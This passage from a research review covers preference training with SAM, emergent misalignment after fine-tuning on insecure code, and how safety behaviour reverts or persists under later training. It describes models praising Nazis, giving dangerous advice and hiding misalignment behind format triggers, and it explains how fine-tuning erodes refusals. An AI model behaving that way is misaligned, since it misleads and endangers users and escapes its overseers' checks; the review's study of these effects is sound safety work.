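| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | None |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 40% |

Doubling the computation for 50 billion tokens adds only about 1% to the total for a run of 4 trillion. These are the best results so far for making a language model more tolerant of updates, although nobody knows why the method failed on music. All the fine-tuning was supervised, and Watts and colleagues leave preference training and reinforcement learning as open questions.

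### SAM in preference training

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, applied SAM during DPO itself to reduce likelihood displacement, the unintended drop in the probability of preferred answers. They trace this drop to the part of the loss that lowers the probability of rejected answers.

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, and one training step pushes down the second. The step lowers the rejected answer's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its probability. With a step size of 1, the logits change by +0.90, −0.94 and +0.04, and the new probabilities are 97.1%, 1.0% and 1.8%. The third answer loses more than half of its probability even though it wasn't rejected, and the most likely answer gains everything the other two lose. If the third answer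 resembles the preferred one, training can make the preferred answer less likely too.

Luo and colleagues analysed this in a simplified model where only the output layer learns. The residual is the difference between the model's probabilities and the target. Along a principal direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies it by about

1 − ημ(λ + ρ̃λ²),

where μ depends on the model's internal state and ρ̃ is a rescaled version of SAM's ρ. Setting ρ̃ to zero gives ordinary training. Pushing an answer down is equivalent to using a negative η, so the residual grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is high. With ημ = −0.5 and λ = 0.4, it grows by 20% per step. A ρ̃ of −1 reduces this to 12%. When λ is 0.05, the same ρ̃ makes almost no difference, so SAM mainly slows growth in the steep directions. The DPO loss already gives the rejected answer a negative sign, so in practice a single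 positive ρ works for both answers.

Full SAM would need too much computation and memory, so their method, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer, which turns the final internal state into logits:

1. Run the model on a pair of answers and keep the final internal states.
2. Calculate the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the output layer's weights.
3. Move those weights a distance ρ along the gradient.
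4. Recalculate the loss from the saved states, and use its gradient to update the whole model from its original weights.

This adds only 2–3% to the training time. The table shows some of the results for DPO, with other language models judging the answers. HH stands for Anthropic-HH, and TL;DR is a set of Reddit posts to summarize:

| Model and test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, HH, wins against the SFT model | 70.5% | 72.3% |
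| Pythia-2.8B, HH, wins against the preferred answers | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, TL;DR, wins against the SFT model | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, TL;DR, wins against the preferred answers | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard, win rate | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.49 | 5.79 |

The method also improved results with two related preference losses. But the gains depend on choosing ρ well. Of the four values they tested on Pythia, only 0.0001 improved all four win rates. On HH, the other three values lowered the win rate against the SFT model from 70.5% to between 65.5% and 69.5%. They tuned ρ but ran plain DPO with its recommended settings, so the comparison somewhat favours their method.

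Flatness is probably not the main reason for the improvement. In Mistral-7B, the sum of the principal curvatures fell by 11%, from 13,370 to 11,860. By the quadratic formula for noise, this would allow only about 6% more noise for the same rise in loss. The answer probabilities give more support to the displacement explanation. When Luo and colleagues tracked them in Pythia on TL;DR, and in GPT-2 on a different set of comparisons, SAM made the preferred answers more likely and kept the model's most confident answers from gaining probability.

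They also tested refusals in Gemma-2B-IT, using preference data that had previously caused displacement. The original model refused 72.3% of the test requests. Plain DPO lowered this to 70.8%, and DPO with logits-SAM raised it to 75.4%. These percentages fit a test set of 65 requests, so the two DPO models would differ by only three refusals. The gain was larger when the researchers first removed the half of the training pairs most likely to cause displacement. Refusals then rose from 78.5% without logits-SAM to 87.7% with it, which would be a difference of six.

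Few other studies have tested flatness-seeking methods in preference training. Luo and colleagues cite work by Lee and Yoon that applied SAM to PPO to make it more robust to changes in rewards and actions. Guo and colleagues tested ASAM, a variant of SAM, in harmless fine-tuning after safety training. ASAM reduced the loss of refusals but did not prevent it. To find out whether flatter preference training protects a model later, researchers would have to run DPO with and without SAM, fine-tune both models on the same harmless data, and compare how many refusals each one keeps.

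## Whether an update persists or reverts under further training

An update can leave a model's old abilities intact and still disappear in the next round of training. Whether it disappears depends mostly on the data in that round, and a test with random noise does little to predict it. Nearly all the evidence comes from SFT, so it applies to preference training only indirectly.

### Narrow training with broad effects

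In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with hidden security flaws. On questions unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

The model could have learned only to write insecure code, without becoming generally misaligned. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that this narrow solution is harder to learn than the general one. They compared the training loss each solution reaches for a given update norm, and how much noise raises that loss. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, summarize the result as showing that general misalignment takes a smaller update and is more stable.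 A KL penalty kept the misalignment from spreading, but it spread after a little further training without the penalty.

A model with two weights shows how a narrow update can become general once a penalty is removed. Suppose the model's tendency to give bad medical advice is g + n/4, where g makes advice worse on every subject and n makes it worse only in medicine. The training loss is lowest when this tendency is 1. The general solution, g = 1, is an update of length 1, while the narrow solution, n = 4, is four times as long. Suppose a penalty has held g at zero while n has grown to 3.2, giving a tendency of 0.8. When the penalty is removed, gradient descent moves g four times as fast as n, so g accounts for 94% of the remaining 0.2 increase. The model's advice gets worse on every subject after its weights move a distance of 0.19.

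If the narrow solution already fit the data perfectly, the gradient would be zero and removing the penalty would change nothing. But language models almost always have some loss left to reduce, so the solution is unlikely to stay narrow once the penalty is gone.

Kaczér and colleagues ran their own tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using four sets of subtly harmful answers. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then to questions from the training subject:

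| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | 5% selected ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90%, but it also cut the narrow behaviour by 31% to 62%. This is unsurprising, because the penalty was calculated on the harmful examples themselves, where it opposes what the model is supposed to learn. The last column comes from mixing in ordinary instructions and answers to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does. With this mixture, the model learned the narrow behaviour fully and hardly generalized it. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern holds for all four subjects. The narrow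 solution therefore seems hard to learn mainly when the training data contain no examples that the general solution fits poorly.

### How general is the general solution?

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports relatively high cosine similarities between updates from different harmful datasets, and linear mode connectivity between the resulting models. We would expect both findings if each dataset pushed the model toward the same general solution.

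*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment the model already had. In control runs by Kaczér and colleagues, training on good answers about the same subjects raised general misalignment from 0.1% to 1.3% for code, and to at most 0.3% for the other three subjects. Fine-tuning alone could therefore account for up to a third of the effect in code but almost none of it in the other subjects. Harmful answers might still erode alignment in a way that good answers do not.

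Models also learn the general solution less reliably than the two-weight model suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after those models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, whereas in the two-weight model g grows fastest from the start. A general tendency might grow steadily and show up in answers only once it passes a threshold. That would explain the late appearance, but not why most models showed no consistent misalignment.

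Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early. With medical data, this prevented a general loss of truthfulness in 67% of cases. However, stopping early may mean the model fits the training data less well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none gave better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

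### The insecure-code direction

Chen and colleagues propose a geometric explanation of emergent misalignment. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they calculated the gradient on insecure code and the gradient on secure answers to the same prompts, then moved the weights along each direction. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, stayed level over an equally wide range in both directions. But the model stopped refusing the harmful requests in AdvBench much sooner along the insecure direction than along the secure one. They infer that training on insecure code takes a model out of its safety basin while leaving it inside its capability basin.

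The secure answers are a good control because both datasets use the same prompts. The plot shows that a model can lose refusals along this direction without losing knowledge. But it does not measure emergent misalignment, which concerns bad answers to harmless questions and can increase while a model keeps refusing harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and found many more misaligned answers to harmless questions, but no strong effect on a benchmark of harmful requests.

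The plot also does not explain why the gradient on insecure code should point toward bad advice about anything else. It follows a straight line, which training may soon leave. Measuring answers to harmless questions along an actual fine-tuning run would be a more direct test.

### The compression argument for reversion

Good behaviour can also be short-lived. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that aligned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data than alignment did. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

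Their argument treats a language model as a compressor. Storing a token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. One model of limited size has to compress the pretraining text, the alignment data and any later fine-tuning data together. As the later data grow, the fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to its size:

(size of dataset) × (change in KL divergence between model and dataset) ≈ the same for every dataset.

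If the pretraining set is a thousand times as large as the alignment set, training on new data disturbs the model's fit to the alignment set about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the softer spring stretches further.

A small calculation shows how such a relation can arise. Suppose 10,000 pretraining examples contain 10% refusals and 1,000 alignment examples contain 90%. A model that fits the combined data refuses 17.3% of the time. Adding 100 examples without refusals lowers this to 17.1%. The loss on the alignment data rises by 0.0080 nats, while the loss on the pretraining data changes by 0.0008, a tenth as much. At the best joint fit, the total gradients from the two datasets are equal and opposite, so the average gradient per example is ten times as large in the smaller dataset.

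In this example, the fit to the pretraining data improves slightly. In Ji and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a particular distribution of probabilities over possible texts, the fit to both datasets gets worse.

The larger problem is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all the data at once, whereas developers train on these datasets one after another. The last stage, alignment training, no longer includes pretraining text by the time it ends, so nothing forces the influences of the two datasets to balance. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to run the experiments than as an explanation of their results.

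### How quickly aligned models revert

Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to train a model back to an earlier state than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned three pretrained Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three points in the run. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward). Backward training had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096.

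This consistency is impressive, but training loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are. If earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training backward would give a lower loss even if it were no easier. The test also compares points within one fine-tuning run and does not include training a model back to its pretrained state.

In the second experiment, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the first kind of example started with higher scores, but those scores fell faster and levelled off lower.

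A higher starting score can explain a faster fall. If every 100 unsafe examples halve the gap between a model's score and a floor of 20, a model that starts at 100 loses 40 points in the first round and one that starts at 60 loses 20. But that process would never make the better-trained model finish lower, so the fact that it did is the more interesting result. The experiment still cannot distinguish a return to pretrained behaviour from learning the unsafe data, because both make the model less safe.

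Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the initial fall was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in TinyLlama, a small open model, after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion. Ji and colleagues attribute both effects to elasticity. However, larger models may learn more from each new example, and longer pretraining may have made TinyLlama more fragile, as Springer, Goyal and colleagues found with OLMo-1B.

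*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual examples and argues that those with large gradients cause the most reversion.

### A replication and a different theory

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on newer pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Safety again fell quickly to its starting level when they switched to unsafe data. But this happened regardless of how long the safe training had lasted, so the results do not support the rule that deeper alignment reverts faster. Models that had become broadly misaligned were just as unstable, and a few training steps on good answers removed most of the misalignment.

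Their theory makes no use of the amount of pretraining data. Let p be the probability of an aligned answer. In a simplified case where training on one answer does not affect others, the part of an SFT step that does not depend on the new data changes p in proportion to

p(1 − p) × [ −p C₊ + (1 − p) C₋ ].

Here C₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the aligned answers, where the probabilities are first scaled to add up to one, and C₋ is the same sum for the other answers. Each sum is 1 if there is a single possible answer and 0.1 if there are ten equally likely ones.

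With p = 0.9 and C₋ = 0.1, the bracket is −0.89 if the model always refuses in the same words, and −0.08 if it has ten equally likely ways of refusing. The pull away from refusing is therefore about eleven times as strong in the first case.

If both sides have equal variety, this pull leads toward p = 0.5, regardless of how the pretrained model behaved. The simplified formula therefore explains why one-sided behaviour is unstable, but not why a model would return to its pretrained behaviour.

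Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about variety with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to many different styles. Models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when compared at equal levels of safety. This happened with further training on harmful data and on Alpaca, which they chose as unrelated to safety. But Alpaca's mostly compliant answers are not really neutral, and the models had already trained on them before learning to refuse. The results support using varied safety data, but they do not isolate a pull that is independent of the new data.

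### What remains after a behaviour has gone

A model that has reverted may still differ from one that never learned the behaviour. Huang and colleagues gave models different amounts of safety training, reversed it until their safety scores returned to the original level, and then repeated the safety training. Models that had more safety training in the first round relearned safe behaviour faster. The same happened with broad misalignment, so a model that good data seem to have repaired may relapse after only a few bad examples.

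Standard tests can miss misalignment that remains after further training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on a small number of correct answers, even on a different subject, suppressed the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues used much longer corrective training. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard questions, but still gave misaligned answers when asked to reply with a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data.

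Mixing the two kinds of data from the start had a similar result. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for this format. The narrow solution Kaczér and colleagues obtained by mixing in ordinary data might also have such hidden triggers. Dubiński and colleagues cite one case that directly involves preference training. In that study, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that RLHF after misaligned training left the misalignment in place in some contexts.

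An update can also appear to last because of a superficial difference in the data. Rao and colleagues trained a model on alternating rounds of risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer test prompts also substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment.

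### Stability under noise and stability under training

A solution is stable under noise if random changes to the weights hardly affect it, and stable under continued training if further gradient steps leave it in place. Noise tolerance depends mainly on curvature, whereas each training step follows the slope of the new loss.

General misalignment is stable under noise and survives more training on the data that produced it, but a few training steps on good answers can suppress it. Stability under training therefore depends on the next dataset, which a noise test leaves out. Model size may affect the two kinds of stability in opposite ways. Larger models tolerated more noise in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but lost their fine-tuned behaviour faster with further training in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

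Developers and users often fine-tune a model again after preference training, so the update must be stable under continued training to last. Tolerance of noise matters more when they round the weights to save memory. The reference policy does not protect the update during later fine-tuning, because an ordinary SFT run includes neither the KL penalty nor the preference data. For example, Guo and colleagues' DPO-trained model lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data.

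Ji et al. and Huang et al. used SFT both to instil behaviour and to reverse it, so their results cannot show whether preference training reverts faster or slower than SFT. Huang et al.'s formula suggests that preference training should be easier to reverse when it concentrates probability on a few favoured answers than when it reaches the same refusal rate with many different answers.
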